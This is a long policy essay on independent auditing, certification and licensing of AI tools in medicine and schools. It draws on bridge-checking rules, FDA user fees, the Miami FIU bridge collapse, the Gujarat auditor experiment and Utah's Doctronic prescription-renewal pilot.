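The Cambridge result is a weaker argument for a pause than it looks, because most pupils in England's plan would not otherwise have a human tutor. The comparison with the search-engine group is more relevant to them. The lack of long-term evidence is a stronger reason for caution, but a pause that also stopped trials would prevent anyone from collecting that evidence.

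Pausing the wider rollout while trials continue seems easier to defend. The 146 classes in the sample-size example hold about 3,650 pupils, less than 1% of the 450,000. If more schools wanted the AI tutors than the pilot could supply, the department could draw lots for places, as in a staged hospital rollout, and test pupils from both the chosen and the unchosen schools without AI at the end of the year. To learn about dependence or lost practice, it would have to follow the pupils for several more years, and by then the schools that lost the draw would probably want the tutors too.

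## Independent checking and who pays for it

Many of the people who test AI products also build or sell them. OpenAI staff worked on the Penda clinic study, and Google's LearnLM team reported on its own tutor. Their work may be honest, but a hospital or school deciding what to buy has good reason to want an independent check, meaning a review of the safety evidence by people who neither produced it nor answer to those who did.

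Checkers have to be paid, and one whose fee comes from the company under review may find it hard to stay independent. British bridge rules, the FDA and European product law each handle this problem differently.

### Bridges: a second team repeats the calculations

After the bridge failures of the early 1970s, Britain's transport ministry decided to keep examining the criteria and methods behind each design, but to have an independent checker verify the arithmetic. Under Standards for Highways' *CG 300* (2025), a since-replaced version of the trunk-road rules for this process, the designer proposes a category for the structure and the Technical Approval Authority has to agree.

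- Categories 0 and 1 cover simple structures, such as most single spans under 20 metres. Another engineer checks the design and may belong to the designer's own team.
- Category 2 covers whatever falls outside the other categories. A separate team does the check, but it can work for the same company.
- Category 3 covers complex structures, including any with a span over 50 metres, a novel design or critical parts that are hard to inspect. The checker must come from a separate organisation.

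For category 3, the designer proposes the checking firm, and the authority accepts the firm only if it has the right experience. The checker builds its own model of the bridge and does its own calculations without seeing the designer's. The two teams may compare results as they go, and they must tell the authority about any disagreement they can't settle. The authority does not review the calculations. According to Standards for Highways, the designer and the checker remain responsible for their own mistakes even after the authority gives its approval. The checker's fee is normally part of the project's cost, whoever signs the contract.

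By these criteria, a language model would probably belong in category 3, because its design is novel and the parts that matter are hard to inspect.

### Medicines: public reviewers and industry fees

Companies have paid the FDA to review their drugs since 1992, when Congress introduced user fees to speed up decisions. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year, and fees fund roughly two-thirds of the human drug programme. The company cannot choose its reviewers, and it owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

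FDA reviewers receive individual patients' data and often rerun the company's statistics. Inspectors visit factories and some trial sites. But the agency does not repeat the trial, so it depends on the company to have tested a sensible question and recorded the results truthfully. If reviewers miss a danger, injured patients can often sue the company but rarely the government. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a claim that the warnings were inadequate.

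The fees still give the industry some influence, mainly over timing. Congress renews them every five years, after the FDA negotiates performance goals, including review times, with the companies. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than others, although FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, fees can affect the quality of a review even when no company can buy an approval.

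### European products: the maker hires an assessor

Private companies called notified bodies check many of the products sold in the European Union, in a process called conformity assessment. A national accreditation body vets each company before a government authorises it. The product's maker chooses and pays the notified body, which reads the technical documents, audits the maker's quality system and may test samples.

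The British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes standards and sells certification, is one of these assessors. BSI (2026) says the Dutch accreditation body gave it temporary accreditation in March 2026 to assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, under the EU's AI Act. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that the inspection company Dekra is offering the same service, so makers will have a choice of assessor.

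This arrangement failed with breast implants. The French company PIP filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone until the French regulator caught it in 2010. The German assessor TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system for years, but PIP's staff knew about its visits in advance and hid the evidence. French courts ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate thousands of women, but Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim in 2017. European device law now requires unannounced visits.

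| | British category 3 bridge | FDA drug review | European conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The designer proposes; the authority must agree | The FDA assigns its own staff | The maker, from a list of authorised bodies |
| Who pays? | The project | Industry fees and taxpayers | The maker |
| What does the checker see? | The agreed criteria and the design | Trial data, manufacturing details, some sites | Technical documents, the quality system, sometimes samples |
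| Does it repeat the work? | Yes, with its own calculations | It reanalyses the data but does not rerun the trial | Mostly it reads and audits |
| Who is liable for a mistake? | The designer and the checker, each for their own work | Mainly the company | Mainly the maker; courts have disagreed about assessors |

In the EU, an independent notified body must assess most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. School software usually doesn't need outside assessment, and even the makers of exam-marking systems can carry out the AI Act's assessment themselves.

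### The bridge in Florida

On 15 March 2018 a 174-foot span of an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto an eight-lane road in Miami. It killed a worker and five people in cars, and injured ten others. The probable cause, according to NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, was errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, in the calculations for a joint where two truss members met the deck. According to Construction Dive, the load on the joint was almost twice what FIGG had calculated, and FIGG had also overestimated the joint's strength.

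Florida required a separate firm to review complex designs like this one. FIGG first wanted another of its own offices to do the review, but then hired Louis Berger, an outside engineering company. ENR, an engineering trade magazine, reported that Louis Berger first offered to do the review for $110,000, then cut its price to $61,000. The accident board's vice chairman said the firm had lowered its bid to win the work and had also reduced the scope of the review (ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction Team for Miami Bridge Collapse*).

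Louis Berger did not check the joints in detail. It also left out the stages of construction, when the span would have to stand without the rest of the bridge, and the span fell during one of those stages. Federal workplace-safety investigators thought a check of that stage could have revealed the weakness. ENR reports that the engineer who did the review told them the small fee had limited the review's scope. Louis Berger still certified that the review had followed the state's rules. FIGG later said it had not known how much had been left out, even though it had hired Louis Berger and agreed the contract.

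The state could have stopped this earlier. Its website wrongly listed Louis Berger as qualified to review complex concrete bridges, which the transportation department called a "technical error" (GlobeSt, 2019). The accident board concluded that the department should have verified the firm's qualifications (Informed Infrastructure, *Load, Capacity Calculation Errors, Inadequate Peer Review Led to Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*).

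Then cracks appeared at the joint. FIGG's engineer did not recognise how serious they were and drew up a repair plan without having it independently reviewed. The road was still open when the bridge fell, as a crew carried out the plan by tightening steel rods inside one of the truss members.

The reviewer, Louis Berger, was formally independent, but that did very little good. In Britain, the 53-metre bridge would have been in category 3 because of its length, the tensioned steel in its concrete and its unusual design. The authority would have had to approve the checker, and the checker would have had to examine all aspects of the design. Those two rules might have mattered more than Louis Berger being a separate company.

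An underpaid evaluator of AI could go wrong in much the same way. Paying a doctor an illustrative $100 an hour to score 13,000 medical answers, at five minutes each, would cost about $108,000. A budget of $61,000 would cover about 7,300 answers. If none of them contained a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate, by the rule of three, would be about 4 in 10,000, compared with 2.3 in 10,000 for the full set. That loss of precision is tolerable if the evaluator reports it. It would be much worse to sign the certificate after skipping the hard cases to save money, as Louis Berger skipped the joints.

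### What an AI evaluator needs

Repeating the maker's testing is cheaper for software than for drugs. An evaluator can write its own test cases from a product's stated use, without seeing the maker's cases, then compare its results with the maker's. This is close to what a British bridge checker does. To test a product this way properly, evaluators need several things from the maker.

The evaluator has to test the product with the same instructions, filters and data sources that patients or pupils will get. A model reached through a developer's interface may be set up differently, so the evaluator could find faults that the product's filters would catch, or miss faults that its instructions cause.

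Evaluators can see what people ask by reading samples of real conversation logs, with names and other identifying details removed. An evaluator with access to such samples could have checked OpenAI's objection that the test of ChatGPT Health did not reflect typical use.

**Version history.** If a supplier changed the model in April, a hospital reading a report from March needs to know.

Secret test questions are hard to keep out of a model's training data when the product runs on its maker's computers, because the maker receives every prompt. The maker can promise not to store the prompts, or the evaluator can replace each question after using it.

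**Permission to publish.** Evaluators often sign confidentiality agreements to get access. If the maker can veto the report, customers will mostly see good results.

Many AI companies' terms of use forbid the kind of hostile testing that finds serious faults, and researchers who break those terms risk losing their accounts or being sued. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety testing.

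Companies have good reasons to limit some of this access. Logs contain private medical details, and a full description of a product's filters would help people get round them. An evaluator could inspect such material on the company's premises or under a confidentiality agreement that protects the secrets but lets the evaluator publish its verdict.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists obstacles facing Britain's private AI testers, including access to information, a shortage of skills and uncertainty about the quality of their work.

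### Laboratories and hospital certificates

In a December 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nigam Shah, John Halamka and colleagues, including two federal officials, proposed a national network of health AI assurance laboratories. Developers would submit their tools to a laboratory, which would test them on patient data and report how well they worked for different groups. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include large hospital systems and technology companies, took up the idea and drafted rules for certifying laboratories.

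A shared laboratory could save a small clinic from testing every product it buys. But some of the coalition's members develop or invest in medical AI, and Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large companies could end up judging their smaller competitors. The draft rules required laboratories to disclose their commercial ties to developers, which would help a clinic decide how far to trust a report but wouldn't remove the ties. Even an impartial laboratory's report can mislead a rural clinic if the test data comes mainly from big university hospitals.

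In September 2025 CHAI published guidance for hospitals with the Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits most American hospitals. The guidance's seven elements include AI policies, patient privacy, monitoring of the tools in use, reporting of safety incidents and staff training. The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with a voluntary certification.

Such a certificate would describe how a hospital manages AI, but it wouldn't show that any particular product works, much as inspecting a hospital pharmacy doesn't show that a drug works. The certificate is still worth having, because Penda's tool helped only after managers had coached staff to act on its warnings. The Joint Commission could have a lot of influence if it ever made the guidance compulsory, since its accreditation helps hospitals qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for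 older people. But hospitals choose and pay the Joint Commission, so the question about fees applies to it too.

### BSI and TÜV test language models

BSI launched several AI assurance schemes in October 2026. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports that they cover high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management. The language model scheme is for models that a company has adapted for its own purpose. BSI offers to test them against "measurable criteria for quality, safety, and fitness for purpose".

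The new scheme differs from the best-known AI certificate, which is for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers a company's management system: who is responsible for AI, how the company assesses risks and what records it keeps. The British and Dutch accreditation bodies have both accredited BSI to issue these certificates, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). A company could meet the standard and still sell an AI tutor that gives students the answers. Buyers may not notice the difference between the two schemes when both documents carry the same assessor's name.

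The value of the new test will depend on details such as how many cases it uses, who writes them and whether BSI repeats the test after an update. A customer should ask about these details before giving much weight to a pass.

Germany's TÜV organisations, private inspection bodies best known for checking cars, also certify AI. Their first joint AI certification programme completed its pilot and entered regular operation in November 2026 (TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*). In a separate statement, TÜV-Verband, their association, argued that independent bodies should test powerful AI models before they go on the market. Its members would be obvious candidates for that work, which doesn't make the proposal wrong but is a reason to ask who would oversee them.

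### Ten school products, on paper and in use

Between September and December 2025, the EDDS Institute, which audits educational technology, examined ten products widely used in British schools. Its auditors read each supplier's documents, inspected the software, watched it in operation and looked at how the company was organised. They compared what suppliers promised in the documents with what they could see. The institute described the results in written evidence to Parliament's Education Committee.

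The suppliers mostly showed compliance through policies and statements, but could not show working controls. In several cases the institute found missing or incomplete data protection impact assessments, which organisations must carry out before using personal data in risky ways. Some suppliers had little evidence of security testing or had not clearly assigned responsibility for children's data. Several products had weak or undocumented safeguarding controls, and rules for AI features were often basic or missing.

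Compliance documents were also a poor guide to the quality of the software. Some products with impressive documents lacked practical safeguards, and some technically solid products had poor governance. A school that compared only the documents could therefore choose the worse product. Each school or local authority now has to compare products itself, often without anyone who can inspect software, and many are examining the same products. One shared audit would avoid a lot of duplicated work.

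The audits are limited evidence. They covered ten products, which may not represent the market, and did not measure learning. The institute does not say how many of the products had each fault. It also promotes its own audit method, so it has an interest in showing that audits are needed.

The biggest limitation for schools is that the institute withheld the suppliers' names, citing legal and market sensitivity. A head teacher can learn from the findings that some popular products have serious gaps, but not whether the school uses one of them. England's proposed certification scheme for school AI would have the same weakness if it published only the names of products that passed.

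### Auditing the developers

Other proposals would audit the companies that build the models. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, started an institute in January 2026 to promote such audits. He and his colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, outsiders test a company's systems with limited access, roughly as some do now. At the highest, auditors would have enough continuous access to detect a company trying to deceive them.

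An audit of this kind can cover questions that a test of one medical product can't, such as whether the developer tells its customers about changes to the model. It doesn't replace the product test, because a developer with excellent security may know nothing about how a hospital has connected the model to its prescribing system.

A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI. An early version gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That protection would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but it would also have given them more reason to choose a lenient certifier. A successful check gives British bridge designers no such protection.

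Six large companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, so the choice of auditor is becoming a practical matter.

### Should companies choose their own auditors?

The main arguments for private auditors are speed and skill. A government agency can take years to write rules and hire staff, and it competes for AI specialists with companies that pay far more. Private firms can recruit faster, specialise in fields such as paediatrics or exam marking, and work in several countries. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set safety goals and license private regulators to meet them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Governments could withdraw the licence of any regulator that let standards slip, and competition would push the rest to find better methods.

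Competition could also make auditors more lenient, since an auditor that fails too many products may lose customers to one that fails fewer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities turned out to be very poor. Capture, in which a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks, can happen without bribery because the auditor wants to be hired again.

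A maker can benefit from shopping around even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault, and a maker quietly tries three of them and shows customers only a pass. If the assessors' mistakes are independent, its chance of getting at least one pass is:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

The chance that the faulty product gets a certificate has risen from one in five to almost one in two, even though nobody has lied. Publishing failures as well as passes would remove most of this advantage.

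The best evidence on how to fix auditors' incentives comes from audits of factory pollution. In Gujarat, in western India, certain factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, run with the state regulator. About half kept the usual system, in which the factory chose and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

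Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced random assignment, the pooled fee and the repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect.

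All three could work for AI products. Suppliers would pay into a fund according to the size and risk of the product, much as drug companies pay the FDA, and the fund would choose an assessor at random from those qualified in the field. The assessor's qualifications matter as much as the random choice, because a random choice from a list like Florida's could still have selected Louis Berger. In a narrow field there may be only two or three competent assessors, and some may already consult for the supplier.

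Re-audits deter leniency only if the penalties are large enough. Suppose an assessor can expect $20,000 of extra business from being lenient. If the fund repeats one audit in ten, and a repeat exposes a lenient pass 80% of the time, the assessor has an 8% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $250,000 (20,000 / 0.08) for leniency to lose money on average. Losing accreditation could easily cost that much.

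AI re-audits would be harder to interpret than those in Gujarat, where a technician could put an instrument in the chimney. Two careful evaluators can get different results from the same chatbot because they wrote different cases or because its answers vary. The second evaluator would have to rerun the first one's saved cases on the same version and also add new ones. If results on the old cases differed by more than the normal variation between runs, that would suggest careless or lenient scoring. Lower scores on the new cases might only mean that they were harder.

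Publishing failures also requires a safeguard against early withdrawal, because a supplier that expects bad results could cancel the contract before the assessor writes a report. Medical journals dealt with a similar problem by refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. If AI assessors had to register each product and version before testing began, customers could at least see which assessments had started but never finished.

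## Licences for professionals and for AI systems

An assessor can test a product only for uses that somebody has described, and much professional work is hard to describe in advance. A family doctor may see a rash, a panic attack and a suspicious lump in one morning. Her training and exams qualify her for a state licence to use her judgement on whatever patients bring, without a regulator approving each decision. The state can restrict or withdraw the licence if she does badly. A licence also makes a named person answerable for each decision, while a product approval mostly leaves a company answerable.

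Patients bring chatbots the same mixture of problems they bring to doctors, so several doctors and lawyers have proposed licensing medical AI roughly the way states license doctors.

### The engineer's seal

An American civil engineer usually earns an accredited degree, passes an exam on the fundamentals, works for about four years under licensed engineers and then passes a second exam in one branch of engineering. A state board then grants her a licence, which allows her to seal drawings that she prepared or directly supervised. Her seal makes her personally responsible for them. She must not seal work outside her competence, but the board mostly relies on her to judge what she is competent to do.

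In July 1981 two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead of from the roof. That doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and nobody at the engineering firm checked whether they could carry it. The engineers blamed the fabricator, but Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of the firm's head, whose seal was on the drawings.

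Most American engineers have no licence, because states generally exempt those who design products for a manufacturer. The public relies on drawings sealed by a licensed engineer for a bridge, but for a car or a phone it relies on product rules and on being able to sue the company.

### The doctor's exams, supervision and privileges

An American doctor has to pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and, after medical school, train in a hospital as a resident, usually for three to seven years. Senior doctors check nearly everything she does at first, but by the end she may run a ward overnight with a supervisor available by telephone. She can often get her state licence before she finishes residency. The licence covers all of medicine, so a dermatologist could legally perform brain surgery.

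Hospitals grant each doctor privileges only for particular procedures. Hospitals also review outcomes and can suspend privileges over safety concerns, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. State medical boards investigate complaints and can fine a doctor, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence. These actions go into a national data bank, where a hospital in another state can find them.

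These safeguards can all fail. Christopher Duntsch, a surgeon in the Dallas area, killed or seriously injured 33 of 38 patients in about two years before Texas suspended his licence in 2013. One hospital had let him resign without reporting him to the data bank.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

The journal article *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) matches each stage of a doctor's career with one for AI. A product would sit "AI national board examinations" and then do a supervised "residency" in selected health systems. A new federal board would ideally oversee the scheme, though the FDA could keep its role in assessing products before release. Each hospital would decide which licensed functions to allow on its wards, and regulators would publish a database of disciplined models.

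The table compares three related proposals. Craven (2026) describes the first, by Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal, in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. Alon Bergman wrote the second with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, and explained it in an interview with Penn LDI. The third comes from Oscar Freyer and colleagues in Dresden, whose research centre, EKFZ for Digital Health, summarises it in *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare*.

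| | Who grants permission | What the AI must pass | How autonomy widens | How permission is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Blumenthal | The FDA, or a national board run jointly by public and private bodies | The certification exams that clinicians take | Practice under expert clinicians, as in a residency | The certifying body can decertify it |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight | All three USMLE steps, at or above the median of recent human candidates, plus any relevant specialty exams | Clinicians review a set number of its cases; it then gets a defined scope in one setting | The licence expires after one or two years unless the office renews it |
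| Freyer and colleagues | Regulators, through new pathways alongside existing approval | In the long term, structured training like a clinician's | Only after it has performed safely and effectively | On the new pathways, misconduct can send a product back to the ordinary approval route |

Patel and Blumenthal published a first version of their idea in 2024. Patel works for Google, which is developing medical AI, so he has an interest in the outcome. The two authors call their plan "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism", although most people would say that a body that can decertify a product is regulating it.

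Bergman gives the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. A licensed AI there might take histories and recommend next steps, but it could not prescribe without a clinician. Bergman argues that helping existing doctors work faster can't fill a shortage of tens of thousands, and that only AI working with little or no supervision would add capacity. That makes the decision to end the supervised period the most important one in the scheme.

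Freyer and colleagues are more cautious about timing and treat clinician-style qualification as a long-term option. In the nearer term, they favour voluntary pathways in which regulators keep reassessing a product based on data from real use.

A licence for one set of tasks in one kind of clinic is much narrower than a doctor's licence. It looks a lot like approval of a product for a stated use, with a supervised trial and an expiry date added. The narrowness is probably a strength, because it avoids certifying a model as good at medicine in general. But such a licence wouldn't cover the open-ended conversations that made licensing attractive.

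### Exams, copies and punishment

A candidate's answers to a few hundred questions on a medical exam support a conclusion about thousands of other situations. This works partly because the candidates are people with similar educations. Someone who can answer a question on appendicitis has almost certainly examined a painful abdomen too, and can tell when a patient is playing down the pain. A model may have learned to answer the question without any of the other skills a human candidate would usually have.

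Language models score near the maximum on exam-style questions, so Bergman's first hurdle, the USMLE, would stop few current products. Yet the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study gave members of the public no measurable help. One reply is that the exam is only a filter and most of the assessment happens during the supervised period. A licensing body could also replace the USMLE with something closer to the FDA's proposed competency tests.

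A second difficulty is that every copy of a model has the same gaps, so a single gap can affect far more patients than Duntsch could reach. Suppose 1,000 clinics each see ten patients a week who take two drugs that nobody should combine. If each clinic has one doctor and 2% of doctors don't know about the danger, about 200 patients a week get bad advice. If every clinic uses the same model, and there is a 2% chance that the model has this gap, the expected number is still 200, but either nobody gets bad advice or all 10,000 patients do.

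Faults are also easier to correct in copies of a model than in doctors. A report from one clinic reveals a fault in every copy, and the developer can correct them all at once, which is much faster than retraining 1,000 doctors. But somebody has to notice the first case. A pharmacist often catches a doctor's mistake because their knowledge has different gaps, and that protection would weaken if the clinic and the pharmacy used the same model.

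Doctors have a reason to be careful because they can be punished with the loss of their livelihood, but a model has no livelihood to lose. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the hospital liable when a licence is restricted or the task is risky, and the developer liable when the AI has more autonomy. In an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) still call liability "a thorny question" and doubt whether bodies like medical boards could develop the expertise to judge AI.

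Making the supervisor liable is fair only if she can supervise. Chevon Rariy, a member of an FDA advisory committee, told Craven that clinicians are already burnt out and can't realistically audit every output. It makes more sense to hold developers liable for mistakes that no clinician could have spotted. A company that loses the licence for a model used in 1,000 clinics loses far more than a doctor who loses hers, which should make the company careful. But it could retrain the model, rename it and apply again, so a board would have to keep records on companies as well as models.

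Hospital privileges may be the most transferable part of the analogy. Bergman wants every health system to test AI on its own patients, and cites a sepsis warning tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers checked the tool at their own hospital and found that it had missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although the vendor had reported good figures.

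### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah started a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to do this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic, but does not give the company a licence. The parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Either the AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

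A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the software checks a national prescription database for a newer dose. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

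The original list of 191 drugs includes flecainide, the heart drug that increased deaths among heart-attack survivors in the 1980s trial. Doctors still prescribe it for some patients with abnormal heart rhythms, but someone who has had a heart attack since their last prescription generally shouldn't take it. So a renewal can require a medical decision, which in this case depends on whether the software asks the right question and the patient answers accurately.

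The contract widens the AI's autonomy in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

This is like a very short residency. By the rule of three, if the AI made no serious errors in 250 patients, its serious error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. With no serious errors in all 1,250, the upper bound would fall to about 0.24%. The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but its list of benchmarks includes no pass marks.

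In May, Utah published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The figures below are percentages from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, converted to counts for a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| The AI's decision | Requests | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information first |
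| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87, finding the AI too cautious |

A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure is biased in the AI's favour because reviewing the questioned renewals again could only increase agreement. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted, but no second review of those is reported.

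The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had fainted twice and that information didn't include it, the reviewer would probably have agreed with the AI's decision. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could deal with both problems if the evaluators telephone some patients.

After about three months, the state reported no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. In August the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor had to approve every renewal, so the results so far are little evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

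The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which licenses the state's doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that doctors were approving every renewal and that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before the second phase. The state did not suspend the pilot, but it set up a working group with the board. It has also removed one drug from the list and revised the terms to clarify liability, as slides for the board show (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*).

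Patients can still sue Doctronic, but the state promised not to discipline a doctor whose name appears on the AI's prescription renewals, as long as the doctor relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient. Those prescriptions would carry a doctor's name without the usual professional accountability. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries and worried that vendors could later make big changes with less scrutiny.

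Bressman objects to the order of events, in which companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator to accept them, and release the product while promising to study it later. Utah did start with a narrow task and had doctors review every decision before it took effect, which is more protection than most consumer chatbots offer. But it could have consulted the board and set the pass marks beforehand without much delay.

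### Who may judge a machine that does a doctor's work?

American states license doctors, and the FDA regulates the products doctors use. Congress has told the FDA not to interfere when a practitioner prescribes a legally marketed device for a patient. Software that takes a history and renews a prescription is a product that does a doctor's work. After the FDA published its discussion paper in August, some legal experts questioned the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

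Two groups have drafted model bills for states that want to regulate clinical AI themselves. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, would license AI as a new type of provider, on the ground that states have authority over the practice of medicine. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, from ALEC, an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, treats autonomous clinical AI as a professional service rather than a federally regulated device.

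A state can't settle the matter by calling the software a "service", because software meant to diagnose or treat disease can still count as a device under federal law. For now, states have room to experiment mainly because the FDA is holding back, and a new commissioner could change that. Authority over such products can also be unclear within a state. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), a law firm's note, lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas as other states where it is unsettled.

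Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies would prefer one national licence to fifty state ones. Bergman also wants a federal licence that binds the states, but says that only Congress can create one, because an executive order can't override state law. States would keep control over supervision, enforcement and what AI may do. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would instead let an AI system prescribe drugs without a doctor's signature if the FDA had authorised the system and the state allowed it.

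Sharing the decision seems sensible. A model's ability to spot a drug interaction is the same in Utah as in any other state, but states differ in how many doctors are nearby and perhaps in how much risk they will accept to get people treated.

### Licensing the people who build AI

*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) proposes licensing the engineers instead. Anyone who builds AI would need approved training and a licence, and would have to follow codes written by a body of AI engineers. That body could fine or suspend an engineer who, for example, failed to check training data for privacy violations. Injured people could sue for malpractice, and employers would probably pay for the engineers' insurance.

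Sharma's best argument is that a licence would help engineers resist pressure from managers. An engineer told to skip a safety test could answer that she would lose her licence if she did, and the company would be taking a legal risk by overruling her. She could refuse on the day, whereas an audit of the company might find the missing test months later. Sharma also thinks licensing people would favour large companies less than licensing products does, because engineers could take their credentials to a start-up.

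Critics say that AI has no settled standards for a licence to enforce. Sharma replies that medicine also began with crude minimum rules and improved them, and that many people build models without knowing basic statistics. This reply seems right but limited. A code could already forbid testing a model on its own training data, but a bridge engineer's seal certifies more than compliance with such a rule, because she can calculate whether the beam will hold. An AI engineer could honestly certify that her team had run the agreed tests, but not that the model will never recommend a fatal dose.

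Software engineers have also shown little interest in licensing. The national council that writes America's engineering exams introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most candidates did not need a licence, because people who work on a manufacturer's products are exempt. A voluntary scheme for AI would probably attract few applicants for the same reason.

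Responsibility is also hard to assign to one person when hundreds work on a model and other companies then build on it. It is easier to assign for the product a hospital deploys, because one qualified person could sign for its instructions, data sources and dose limits, much as an engineer seals the drawings for a bridge.

### Teachers have licences, but tutors mostly don't

American states license public school teachers, usually after a degree, exams, a background check and a period of supervised teaching. In the United States and England, anyone can work as a private tutor without a licence. An AI tutor would therefore need no licence if it were regulated like a private tutor, but would go through a process much like the one for licensing doctors if it were regulated like a public school teacher.

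Supervised teaching would be fairly easy to copy for AI tutors. A school could start as the LearnLM trial did, with a human tutor approving every message, then check only a sample, and give the AI more freedom one subject and age group at a time. The supervisor would also have to test what pupils can do without the AI.

The exams are less promising. In a 2008 study of New York City schools, Kane, Rockoff and Staiger found that certified and uncertified teachers differed little, on average, in how much their pupils learned, but that teachers with the same status differed a great deal. If a licence is a weak guide to who teaches well, there is little reason to expect a similar one to identify good AI tutors. A classroom trial would be a better test.

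Teacher licensing is more useful for keeping dangerous adults away from children, because a state can bar someone from teaching and other schools can look up the decision. A shared register of AI products that schools have removed for safeguarding failures would do a similar job at little cost. It would not cover chatbots on pupils' own phones, a gap much like the one parents face when they hire a private tutor.

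## Monitoring, updates and withdrawal after release

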